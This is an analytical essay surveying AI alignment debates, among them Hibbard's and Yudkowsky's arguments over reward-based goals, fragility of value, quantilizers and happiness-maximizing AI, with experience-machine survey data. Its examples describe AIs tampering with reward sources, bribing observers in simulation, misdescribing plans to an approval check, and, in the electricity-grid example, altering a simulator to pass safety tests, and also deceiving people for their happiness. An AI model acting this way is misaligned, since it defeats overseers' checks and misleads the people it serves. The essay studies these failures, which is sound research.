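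Hibbard and Muehlhauser agreed that nobody could write down human values accurately. Hibbard was optimistic that a machine could learn them, because translation software had worked badly when linguists wrote the rules and better once programs learned statistically from large amounts of real text. Muehlhauser asked how anyone would turn "learn human values and maximize their satisfaction" into a utility function. The designer would have to decide whether a person with a heavily enhanced brain still counts as human. It was also unclear whether a person's "values" are whatever the brain's reward system encodes or what that person would endorse after long reflection.

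Hibbard replied that these problems don't need a perfect solution. He argued that every reasonable person ranks human extinction close to the worst possible outcome, so any sensible way of combining people's values would do the same. Muehlhauser objected that most people think there are worse fates than death, that many would prefer a fairly painless extinction to the world as it is, and that many terrible futures leave humans alive. Hibbard's argument seems right about an AI whose utility function really comes from people's values, but it leaves open how to give an AI that function. He admitted that he had no proof of a solution and attributed the disagreement to different intuitions. He was more worried about an AI that understood its rich and powerful owners perfectly and served only them.

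That September, in his note on the error in his 2001 column, Hibbard conceded a flaw in everything he had proposed up to 2008. An AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction will modify the people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the general point to Marcus Hutter and to Daniel Dewey, who had written on how an AI could learn its values. He also declared the smiley-face argument "moot". But in both the case of the altered people and that of the chirping speakers, the AI raises its score by interfering with the source of the judgement. Hibbard had therefore accepted much of what Yudkowsky told him in 2006, though he did not put it that way.

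### A design that uses what the AI knows

As a repair, Hibbard (2011) proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an AI's utility should depend on its learned model of the world, and not just on the signals that reach it. An AI rewarded for its camera image gains by covering the lens with a picture of a smile, but it gains nothing by doing so if its utility depends on what it believes is happening in front of the camera.

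The fuller design is in the prize-winning paper of December 2012. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, separates learning about people from acting on the world, and works like this:

1. A learning agent watches people for a period that its designers set. It takes no part in events. Many separate helper programs, no more capable than a human, talk with the people it observes.
2. The agent produces a model of the world that includes a model of each person's values, and reports it.
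3. The designers list all the humans alive at that moment and switch on another agent, which can act.
4. To judge a possible future, the acting agent shows it to a simulation of each listed person, who explores it and gives it a rating from 0 to 1.
5. The acting agent then chooses actions that lead to futures with high average ratings, with extra weight on raising the lowest ones.

Hibbard proved that the learning agent would report its model accurately and do nothing else. The agent scores a model only by how simple it is and how well it explains past observations, so influencing what people do with the report would not raise the score.

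The repair to the 2001 flaw is in the fourth step. The obvious rule for scoring a future would be

score = average rating by people as they would be in that future.

Hibbard's rule is

score = average rating by people as they are now.

Suppose people today would rate an ordinary good future at 0.7 and a future of permanent sedation at 0.1, but a brain operation would make them rate sedation at 1. Under the obvious rule, operating on everyone and sedating them scores 1 and beats the good future. Under Hibbard's rule, the same plan scores 0.1. Fixing the list of people similarly stops the AI from raising its score by creating new people who are easy to please.

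In this design, understanding what people want does lead the AI to act on it. A better model of people makes the ratings more accurate, and a galaxy of smiley faces would score badly because the simulated people would hate it. An AI built this way would know better, in the sense Hibbard intended in 2006.

The design needs a model of every living person, though, and Hibbard gave no practical way to compute one. He acknowledged that the simulated people only look at a future and do not live in it. An AI searching for high ratings might therefore find futures that merely look good to a visitor. Hibbard wanted the machine to relearn people's values from time to time, since values change and children are born, but he thought this could be risky too. He also said he could not prove that the acting agent would avoid all unintended behaviour.

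Hibbard's *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, another paper from that year, suggests catching mistakes beforehand by running a proposed AI inside a simulated world and letting its designers explore the future it would create there. The simulation only has to show what the AI expects to achieve, not predict the real future. A designer who found the planet covered in smiley faces would know not to build the AI. Because the simulated AI might try to bribe the people watching, Hibbard gave its utility function a cut-off date and kept the results hidden until the run was over. If the world model is good enough to contain the dangerous cases, this answers part of Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody labels them in time.

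Hibbard's tone also changed. In 2006 Yudkowsky had accused him of predicting the AI's behaviour by putting himself in its place. In his online book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard warned readers not to anthropomorphize when they predict how AI agents will act, and said there are too many possible unintended actions to guard against one at a time. Years later Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, argued in *Human Compatible* that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), Hibbard took the resemblance to his own design as vindication.

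### Loosemore and the checking code

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, later defended Hibbard's original objection. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) attacked scenarios in which an AI that is supposed to make people happy drugs them, bottles them or tiles the galaxy with smiles. He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed such a plan, so it is odd to call the same plan superintelligent.

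Loosemore then proposed that one part of the AI could check its planned actions against what the programmers had said they wanted. He noted that Yudkowsky had called a check of this kind an extremely good idea in 2011. But Yudkowsky went on to warn that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that must consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains first.

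That is a good question, because the answer depends on the AI's design. An AI that maximizes approval could efficiently get more of it by rewiring the programmers. But an AI that needs approval before it can carry out any plan would also need approval for the rewiring, and the programmers would refuse. Yudkowsky's answer deals only with the first design. Loosemore, however, did not explain how to build a check that a much cleverer system could not get round, for instance by describing its plan in a misleading way.

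Loosemore argued that the scenarios depend on a machine that reasons with explicit logical statements and treats its conclusions as beyond question, which he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thought a real intelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong. If told that its dopamine plan came from a design error, it would reconsider, and the scenario works only if the machine answers "I don't care." He expected future AI to work more like a brain, with huge numbers of simple elements settling many weak constraints at once, so that no single faulty goal statement could take control. He pointed out that the roughly seven billion human minds already worked this way, while no intelligence of the logical kind had yet been built.

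Loosemore was right that capable AI would not consist of hand-written logic. But Yudkowsky's example had been a trained neural network from the start, which was what Hibbard had complained about. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* also points out a gap in Loosemore's infallibility charge. An AI could accept that its logic is fallible and still have no notion that its goal might be mistaken. If its goal is to make human brain chemistry resemble some training data, then what its programmers meant instead is just another fact about them. Similarly, people know that sexual desire exists because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway.

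### Understanding that arrives too late

A superintelligence could therefore understand that its programmers did not mean pictures of smiles and still not care. Whether it cares depends on when its builders fix its goals. Programmers have to write the first version of a self-improving AI before it is intelligent enough to understand what they meant, so they cannot ask the later superintelligence how to write it. By the time the AI does understand, its existing goals determine what it does with that knowledge.

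An instruction like "when you are clever enough to know what we meant, do that" does not solve the problem. Somebody still has to define "what we meant" for the early, stupid version, and if that definition is mistaken, a later version that pursues it has no reason to correct it.

*Friendly Superintelligent AI* (2018), by the philosopher Michael Prinzing, faces the same difficulty. It proposes that programmers instruct the machine to love humanity. Hibbard had asked for "unconditional love for all humans" in 2001. Most goals one could give an AI can be satisfied in some perverse way, and love is appealing because a person who loves you does not look for one. But love also leads some parents to smother their children. A machine that reliably acted on the best sense of the word would already be doing what its designers meant, and telling it to "be good" would work just as well. Without that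 reliability, the programmers would be depending on another short word to convey everything they want.

One weakness of the argument from timing is that it assumes an AI comes to understand people only after its builders can no longer change its goals. If a system understood human wishes well while it was still weak and easy to retrain, its builders could try to use that understanding to set its goals, as critics of Yudkowsky later argued about the language model GPT-4. They would still have to make the system act on what it understood, but they would not have to define "what we meant" from scratch.

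## Why not add exceptions until the goal is safe?

When somebody finds a perverse way to satisfy a goal, the obvious response is to add an exception forbidding it. Hibbard did this in 2006 with a rule that the AI count the dead as maximally unhappy. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, posted in November 2007, Yudkowsky argued that if the machine is powerful enough, the designer would have to keep adding exceptions until they covered everything the designer cares about.

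His main example has no AI in it. In a note he added in 2024, he stressed that the essay is about how much a machine would have to value, not how much it could understand.

### The Outcome Pump

The Outcome Pump is an imaginary device that uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until a specified outcome happens. If the user asks for heads and tosses a coin, the Pump undoes every toss that lands tails, so the coin comes up heads. The Pump never breaks the laws of physics, and if the outcome is too unlikely, the time machine fails.

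The user can also express degrees of preference by giving each outcome its own chance of a reset. Suppose the Pump resets time after 99 per cent of heads and 1 per cent of tails. Heads then survives with probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and tails with probability 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails. A user who can score each outcome can therefore make high-scoring outcomes more likely. The Pump is an optimizer with no mind, so nobody can blame its mistakes on stupidity or malice.

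In Yudkowsky's example, the Pump's user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and the user's elderly mother is inside. The Pump doesn't accept instructions in English, so the user shows it a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky, which fits the request because it takes her far from the centre.

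The Pump has a safeguard, an Emergency Regret Button that almost certainly resets time when pressed. The button is meant to steer the Pump away from futures the user would regret, but it detects only presses. If a falling, burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button, that future still scores well.

Suppose the user forbids explosions. The mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky imagines a longer wish that also rules out crumbling the walls until the building has no boundary, and waiting for the fire to burn out so that a rescue worker can carry out the body. Each exception rules out one method, and the Pump uses the next best one. If the user keeps adding exceptions, the wish eventually becomes a giant table of the user's verdicts on every possible course of events.

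General exceptions rule out far more bad outcomes than specific ones, but the user would still need many of them. "No explosions" leaves out the reason for the exception, which is that an explosion would kill the mother. "She must survive" excludes both the explosion and the fall, but the user also cares whether she is badly burned, whether the rescue traumatises her and whether she can see her family again. Other things matter besides the mother. Yudkowsky asks whether her rescue would be worth the life of the family dog, or of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor.

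### How long is the full list?

Yudkowsky put the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million random coin tosses almost always has to be about as long as the list of results. A human brain is finite, so some finite program would reproduce all of a person's judgements. Yudkowsky claimed that even the shortest such program is large, and concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

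A shorter wish must therefore leave out part of what the person values, and a powerful optimizer can then satisfy the wish by sacrificing that part. He gave no estimate of how long a complete wish would be. His evidence is that anyone can easily keep adding to the list of things that matter in a burning building.

In *Complexity of Value* (2016), Yudkowsky limited the thesis to an AI that has to act rightly without looking at humans any further. The restriction matters because a short instruction can refer to a long description. "The third book on that shelf" specifies every sentence in the book in six words. Similarly, according to the 2007 essay, some genies could safely be given the wish "do what I should wish for" because they already share the wisher's standards. The thesis is therefore a strong argument against writing out human values by hand, but a much weaker one against Hibbard's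 2012 design, which obtains them from models of living people. Somebody still has to make sure the design refers to the right thing.

### What if only one value is missing?

A long description can still be useful with part of it missing, as a cookery book is without one of its pages. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that human values are in some places more like a password, which is useless without one of its characters.

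Yudkowsky imagined a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds one superb experience and replays it forever. He expected most possible maximizers to behave like this, looking for something new only while that might lead to something better, and then repeating the best thing they had found. Another mind values the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it has the feelings without ever discovering anything or helping anybody. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, and the universe ends up with no one conscious to enjoy them. He said he wasn't sure this last case was possible.

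He claimed that some such omissions would each be enough to ruin everything, not that every omission would. He also wasn't asking for the future to look human. He said he would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, but he thought such a galaxy would come about only if something that valued it worked to produce it.

Most of the essay's defence is in earlier posts. The essay itself offers a set of thought experiments, which persuade only readers who share its verdicts. Someone who thinks a superb experience is just as good the billionth time will not accept that the first mind has lost anything.

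### An AI that only answers questions

A designer might try to stop an AI from affecting the world at all, instead of listing everything it must not damage. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky discussed a popular proposal for an "Oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions. People who suggested it often said that it wouldn't need goals. He replied that finding good answers is a difficult search, in which the machine must choose what to find out, which methods to use and how to improve its own code. A badly specified goal of answering questions could lead it to fill the universe with tiny users asking easy questions.

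The next suggestion is usually to forbid every effect on the world except the answers, with an infinite penalty for any breach. But a computer has to move electrons, and its spinning hard drive pulls very slightly on everything nearby. Every action therefore scores minus infinity, and the AI has no basis for choosing between them. Exempting such tiny effects requires a standard for which effects are important, and that brings back the problem the Oracle was supposed to avoid.

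This argument defeats an absolute ban but not a rough limit. Yudkowsky said one could build an Oracle, but only by solving a large part of the Friendly AI problem. But according to the reference entry *Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom cautiously concluded in *Thinking Inside the Box* that Oracles are probably safer than AIs that act freely. In the comments under his essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he reconsidered the idea of an Oracle every year or so because Bostrom took it seriously.

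### A theorem about incomplete goals

The essays argue by example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked under what conditions an incomplete goal must lead to disaster. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The state of the world consists of L quantities that people value, each with a lowest possible level.
- People always prefer more of each quantity, but resources are limited and more of anything uses them up.
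- The machine's stated goal counts only some of the L quantities.
- The machine keeps changing the world until the stated goal is as high as it can go.

Their first result is that if this process settles down, every quantity missing from the goal ends at its lowest level. If a missing quantity were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something the goal does count, and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled.

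This isn't yet a disaster, because the lowest level might be tolerable. The paper's main theorem adds a condition, which is roughly that a big enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, the machine will do at least any given amount of harm, provided that some missing quantity can fall far enough. If the condition doesn't hold, this guarantee fails for some incomplete goal. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition, because each further gain in a counted quantity is worth less while the losses elsewhere continue.

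### Splitting 100 units

A small example shows how this works. Suppose people have 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, a and b, and the true value of a split is

V = log a + log b, with a + b = 100.

The logarithm gives each good diminishing returns, so the best split is 50 of each. If the stated goal counts only a, the machine moves towards a = 100 and b = 0, and log b falls without limit. The last column below gives the number of units that, split evenly, would produce the same value.

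| a | b | V (natural logarithms) | Same value as an even split of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 | 100 units |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 | 80 units |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 | 60 units |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 20 units |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2 units |

The result depends on how low b can go. With a floor of 20, the machine stops at 80 and 20, and people lose only a fifth of the value as measured in the last column. Suppose the world had started with an even split of 40 units, 20 of each good, and the rest unused. A floor of 10 would leave people better off than they began, while a floor of 1 would leave them worse off. Neth (2026) makes the same criticism of the theorem in *Against Proxy Optimization*, using a similar example, and remarks that "the lower bound rescues us". The theorem shows that optimization would be ruinous if the floors were low enough, but whether they are that low is an empirical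 question.

A floor on b is also a simple model of an exception. Suppose people value a third good, c, which nobody mentioned. With a floor of 20 on b, the machine chooses 80 of a, 20 of b and none of c. The exception protects b but not c, which is Yudkowsky's complaint about the burning building.

The result also depends on the logarithm. Ranking splits by log a + log b is the same as ranking them by a × b, and a product is zero if either factor is zero. If the true value were √a + √b, giving everything to a would still preserve about 71 per cent of the best possible value. If it were a + b, nothing would be lost. So the dispute over fragility is largely about whether a lot of one good thing can make up for the absence of another. Yudkowsky uses all his thought experiments to argue that sometimes it can't.

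### Can a nearly correct goal still fail?

Neth also points out that the theorem covers only goals that leave something out. A goal could include everything and get the weights wrong. In the example, a machine that maximizes w log a + (1 − w) log b, with w between 0 and 1 and a correct value of 0.5, gives 100w units to a. A weight of 0.6 produces a split of 60 and 40, which is as good as an even split of 98 units, so a moderate error does almost no harm. A weight of 0.99 produces the bad split of 99 and 1, even though the goal includes both goods.

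*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such cases in general. In one example, a railway junction has two switches and so four settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An AI that agreed exactly with people about the other three settings but rated the crash highest would pass a test that requires 75 per cent agreement and then cause the crash. The paper also proves that in a continuous world, no agreement test that tolerates some error can exclude every catastrophic goal, because a goal can match human values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike in value at the worst possible state.

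This proves that such goals exist, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike is not a natural thing to learn, and they expect most natural goals that pass a strict test to be good. The probability of a bad goal depends on the learner's inductive bias, as it did with the smiley faces.

An older post, *On the fragility of values*, identifies a similar danger. Suppose an AI maximizes true human value U plus a mistaken extra term W, which always lies between 0 and 1. Its choice can fall at most one unit short of the best possible U, because W can't make up for a bigger loss. If one unit is a small amount, the future is still good. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once somebody has written them down in full, but fragile while somebody is still trying to define them. A commenter added that things can be plentiful without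 being anybody's goal, as carbon dioxide is in the modern world. That is true of by-products, but they last only as long as pursuing the optimizer's goal also produces them.

The strong version of the fragility claim is that extreme optimization of slightly wrong values destroys nearly everything. If that is true, two decent people who weigh freedom, pleasure and fairness differently should each dread a superintelligence that perfectly shares the other's values. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to doubt the claim, or to think that people's considered values are more alike than they seem.

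### Patches and information

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closest to a mathematical version of the argument about exceptions. They consider a designer who fixes a goal in advance, based only on outcomes, for an agent that will then learn how the world works and maximize that goal. They proved that the information in a safe goal must satisfy

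bits required ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the best chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the worlds it might be in. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If p is one in a million, the designer needs roughly a million times the information it takes to pick out one safe outcome, because most of the safe outcomes on any list will be unattainable.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI that runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Protective shutdowns cause most outages, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator so that it still passes the tests. The designer could forbid either trick after noticing it. Marklund and colleagues agree that any particular failure can be patched, but argue that there are too many to exclude beforehand. They also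 note that most known cases of such behaviour have been harmless.

The proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A relaxed version sorts outcomes into groups of equal value, but still treats the groups as independent. Human values follow patterns, so someone who knows that people hate being burned can guess what they think of being scalded. A learner that picks up such patterns may need far less information than the formula suggests, though how much less is an open question.

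### Does it help to optimize less?

All these results concern a machine that optimizes very hard for its goal. In his essay, Yudkowsky himself exempts genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". A natural reply is therefore to propose building a powerful machine that doesn't maximize its goal.

According to Goodhart's law, a saying from economics, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Recent mathematical work shows that this is not always so. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on how often extreme values occur in the measurement error compared with the true goal. Suppose a machine scores a billion plans. If the scores are all off by a few points, the highest-scoring plan is probably still a good one. If a single plan breaks the scoring system and gets an enormous score it doesn't deserve, a maximizer will choose that plan. *The Strong,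 Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies what can happen to the true goal as the measure rises, from continued improvement to a fall to its minimum. Throwing the mother into the sky is an extreme error, because the measured distance is huge and the true value is terrible.

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the "quantilizer" in 2016 to deal with such errors. It takes a range of ordinary plans, ranks them by how well they meet the stated goal, and picks at random from the best fraction q instead of taking the best one. If a fraction p of the ordinary plans is disastrous, the chance of picking a disastrous one is at most p/q. With one disaster in a million plans and q set at 1 per cent, that is at most one in ten thousand, whereas a maximizer might choose the disaster every time. This limit applies to a single choice, so the total risk grows if the machine makes many.

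In the example of the 100 units, suppose the ordinary plans are all the possible splits, each equally likely, and q is 10 per cent. The quantilizer then gives between 90 and 100 units to a. On average the result is as good as an even split of about 37 units. This is much better than the maximizer's limitless loss, but worse than choosing a split entirely at random, which would be as good as an even split of about 74. Marklund and colleagues prove, under a modest condition, that there is some imperfect goal for which limited optimization beats having no information at all. They call this result Goldilocks' Law, and it does not show that every imperfect goal will do.

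Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined two other remedies. One limits the machine's impact by requiring it to leave every unmentioned quantity unchanged, so that any gain in the stated goal is a real gain. In the example, a machine that starts with 20 units of each good would raise a to 80 and leave b at 20. But nobody has a list of the unmentioned quantities, and holding everything constant is open to the objection about hard drives.

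The other remedy is to keep changing the goal, with people regularly telling the machine to work on whichever quantities they currently care about most, relative to the resources each one takes. This guarantees improvement for a while if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. If the machine might waste resources, it could do serious damage before the first update, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies leads all the way to the best possible state. The machine repeatedly trades the quantity people care about most against the one they care about least, while keeping everything else fixed. People never have to write out all their values, but they have to notice what is going wrong, and the machine must let them change its goal.

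Quantilizers and regular updates are both partial exceptions to the claim that no safe wish is smaller than an entire morality. They work because they get human values from a source other than the wish. People who want to save someone from a fire call for help or fetch a ladder, and hardly anyone blows up the gas main, so a sample of ordinary human plans already reflects most of what the wish left out. That protection weakens when no human knows how to do the task, such as curing a disease no doctor can cure, because the ordinary plans then contain no solution and the machine has to search beyond them.

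## What is wrong with making happiness an AI's only goal?

Yudkowsky thought that nobody should switch on an AI whose only goal was to maximize happiness, even if its designers had solved the problems described so far, so that it understood happiness as well as any person does. One reason was that people value other things too, such as knowing the truth. Another was that the most efficient way to produce happiness may be one that hardly anybody wants, such as putting an electrode in every brain. He also doubted that "happiness" has clear enough boundaries to serve as a goal.

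Hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, don't accept all of these objections. They can deny that truth has any value of its own, and can even welcome the electrodes. But a machine with a slightly wrong definition of pleasure could ruin the future even by hedonists' standards.

### The joy of discovery in a pill

Yudkowsky once heard the futurist Greg Stock argue that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and replace the real thing. Afterwards, Yudkowsky told him that he would never take one. Stock answered that the pills would be far more fun than research. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said that was why he would make sure to avoid them.

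Yudkowsky's *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but not that happiness is their only reason. If he takes an ibuprofen while writing a blog post, he values the reduction in pain, but it need not be his main reason for taking the pill. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only result that ever matters, not just that it is always among the results.

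His intuition required both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. He considered a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures in a closed room where no one will ever see them, and decided he would not value it. He also cared how people came to be happy. If someone powerful secretly arranged their lives, he would think less of the result, even if they never found out.

One reader replied that if a person values something, valuing it must make them happy, so happiness is by convention the final reason for every action. This saves the theory only by broadening "happiness" to cover whatever people value. The designers of an AI told to maximize happiness in this sense would still need to find out what people value.

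The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, had already described a more thorough version of the pill. His imaginary machine stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank so that they believe they are writing a great novel or making a friend. They choose the experiences beforehand and forget having done so. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things as well as feel that they have done them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

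Nozick later gave an example without a machine. Few parents would wish their child a happy life in which critics only pretended to admire their work, and their spouse and children only pretended to love them. Nozick was also disturbed by machines' "living of our lives for us". A superintelligence that achieved everything for people might do that without deceiving anyone.

*Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness* (2008) applies the point to AI. Yudkowsky imagined a parent who is proud of their daughter for leaving on a one-way voyage to a distant cluster of galaxies, and who knows they will never hear from her again. Then the ship is lost with everyone on board. An AI that values only happiness has no reason to tell the parent, because the news would only cause grief. The AI need not dislike truth to keep the parent deceived. Yudkowsky compared it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat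 Garry Kasparov, which changed how many pieces stood on white squares as it played, although that number was irrelevant to its goal of winning. Training a system on its users' approval can also reward comforting falsehoods, on a much smaller scale.

One of the essay's readers suggested a grander deception, in which the AI studies human psychology, concludes that religion makes people happiest, and stages a god who sets them tasks and a heaven they enter when they die. These people would have purpose, company and hope, so their lives would look much better than life in a tank, but they would be wrong about nearly everything that mattered to them.

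### Would people really refuse the machine?

Nozick and Yudkowsky both relied on readers sharing their reaction. Philosophers have since used surveys to test whether people do, and the results are less one-sided than Nozick expected.

Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. About 87 per cent preferred to stay when told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and half did when told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for what one already has. If people refuse to enter the machine and also refuse to leave it, their refusal to enter is poor evidence that they value reality.

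The experiment had only 24 students for each version, so the share who stayed in the Monaco version could easily have been a third or two thirds instead of half. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 13 per cent chose reality when De Brigard reversed the question, but that figure is for the prison version alone. Reversing the question also doesn't remove the bias, which then favours the machine.

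Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to cancel out the bias with a scenario about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Of 82 people, 54.5 per cent thought Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. Only 16 per cent of another 79 people would plug into Nozick's original machine. Weijers concluded that his fairer scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories that measure a good life by how it feels.

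Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, split this rise of about 40 percentage points into steps. Removing distracting details from the story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing the stranger's past evenly for another 12. The even division was meant to weaken status quo bias, and choosing for a stranger was partly meant to do the same, so the bias might explain up to 24 points. Much of the rest came from people answering a different question from Nozick's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of those who refused his original machine ignored its rules, for example by worrying that it might break down.

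Richard Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that Boris's life in the machine was also much more enjoyable. Someone could value reality and still think the extra pleasure outweighed it. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

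The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this result because Rowland gave people no way to answer that the lives were equally good. That criticism seems too harsh. Rowland asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. People who were indifferent would also have split about evenly. A better objection is that when both lives are equally happy, people give up no happiness by choosing reality, so even someone who gives reality very little weight would choose it. The survey suggests that most people prefer reality, but it doesn't show how much happiness they would give up for it.

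| Experiment | Choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 people | Enter Nozick's original machine | 16% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay in the machine, or leave for a real prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay in the machine, or leave for wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 82 people | A stranger's future, with the machine far more enjoyable | 54.5% |
| Rowland, 81 people | A stranger's future, with both lives equally happy | 10% |
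| Weijers, 140 people | Enter a far more enjoyable machine | 42% |
| Weijers, 101 people | The same, after friends and family have entered their own machines | 68% |

The last two rows are from Weijers's 2018 surveys of American online workers. He suspected that people refuse because they would lose their relationships, and the rise from 42 to 68 per cent supports this. He thought the 42 per cent weakened the machine as an argument against hedonism. But the machine in both surveys supplied improved versions of everyone's friends and family. People who turned down these copies while they could still have the originals apparently wanted the real people, not just happiness, although some may have been thinking of their duties to others, which the instructions told them to ignore.

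When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced Nozick's experience machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A pill leaves a person in the real world with inappropriate feelings, so it is closer to Stock's offer than to Nozick's. Yudkowsky's refusal of the discovery pill is evidently a minority preference, or close to one.

Philosophers don't seem much better at the exercise than other people. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr reported evidence against the claim that their training protects them from bias. He found that 46 per cent of the philosophers who preferred reality had misimagined the scenario in some way, compared with 39 per cent of lay people. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard restates his case, adds risk aversion as an explanation, and points to people who find fulfilment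 in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

The surveys weaken Nozick's argument, since many people would accept a happy illusion in the right circumstances. They give much less support to a happiness-maximizing AI, because it would not offer anyone a choice. Even when asked to imagine that their friends and family had already entered machines of their own, 32 per cent of people refused. The AI would put them in machines too if that made them happier, or first alter them so that they no longer minded.

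### The cheapest way to make happiness

A person can reject Nozick's experience machine without considering the resources it would need, but an AI that maximizes happiness has to consider them, because whatever it uses for one happy mind is unavailable for another.

Yudkowsky guessed that the smiles proposal came from what psychologists call qualitative reasoning, which tracks whether something goes up or down but not by how much. A cook can know that turning up the burner makes water boil faster without knowing how many minutes it will take. Here the reasoning would be that happier people smile more, so an AI rewarded for smiles will do more of what makes people happy, and since happiness is good, building the AI is a good idea. Each step holds for the usual causes of smiles and happiness, but clever minds find new causes. People once got food mainly by hunting and gathering, then by farming,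 and now hospitals feed some patients through tubes.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom named this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", in which an AI satisfies its stated goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. For the goal "make us happy", his example is an AI that implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. If computer copies of people counted as "us", the AI could use fewer resources by recording a minute of bliss and replaying it endlessly on fast computers.

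Suppose an ordinary human life uses 100 units of energy and contains 8 units of happiness, while a stimulated brain in a jar uses 1 unit of energy and contains 10 units of happiness. With 100 units of energy, an AI that maximizes happiness could support one ordinary life, for a total happiness of 8, or 100 brains in jars, for a total of 1,000. It would choose the brains in jars unless an ordinary life contained more than 100 times as much happiness as each brain.

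A machine built to maximize happiness might not keep any humans, even as brains in jars, because machine minds could produce happiness more efficiently. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that human biology limits how long people live and how much joy they can feel, and that these limits may loosen for machine minds. Yudkowsky noted that a goal of happiness alone includes nothing against killing people, because the dead are not unhappy.

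Hibbard's rules, which count the dead as maximally unhappy and average happiness, would discourage killing, but an AI could still raise the average by creating minds that are happier than average. In his talk *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard wanted a superintelligence to value the life satisfaction of "all intelligent minds". That would include machines, so an AI could raise its score by building satisfied ones.

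Today's electrodes are a poor guide to how far wireheading could go, because a superintelligence could presumably find better places to put them. HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism* notes that rats compulsively stimulate their own pleasure centres, but that among human subjects only the depressed or deeply unhappy have done so. It attributes the difference partly to the human reward system being more spread out in the brain.

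### Hibbard's long-term life satisfaction

In June 2006, in a mailing-list discussion of Yudkowsky's draft chapters, a subscriber named Robin Lee Powell told Hibbard that his AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that he had dealt with this objection the year before.

Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, chose happiness as a measure of well-being because he thought letting each person express their own well-being showed more respect for freedom than having designers write a complicated formula for a good life. But he knew of what he called Frankl's paradox of hedonism, that people find happiness through a purpose outside their own pleasure and not by chasing immediate pleasure. He therefore wanted machines to value "long-term life satisfaction", which would require them to have good models of what causes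 it and to give a lot of weight to rewards in the distant future.

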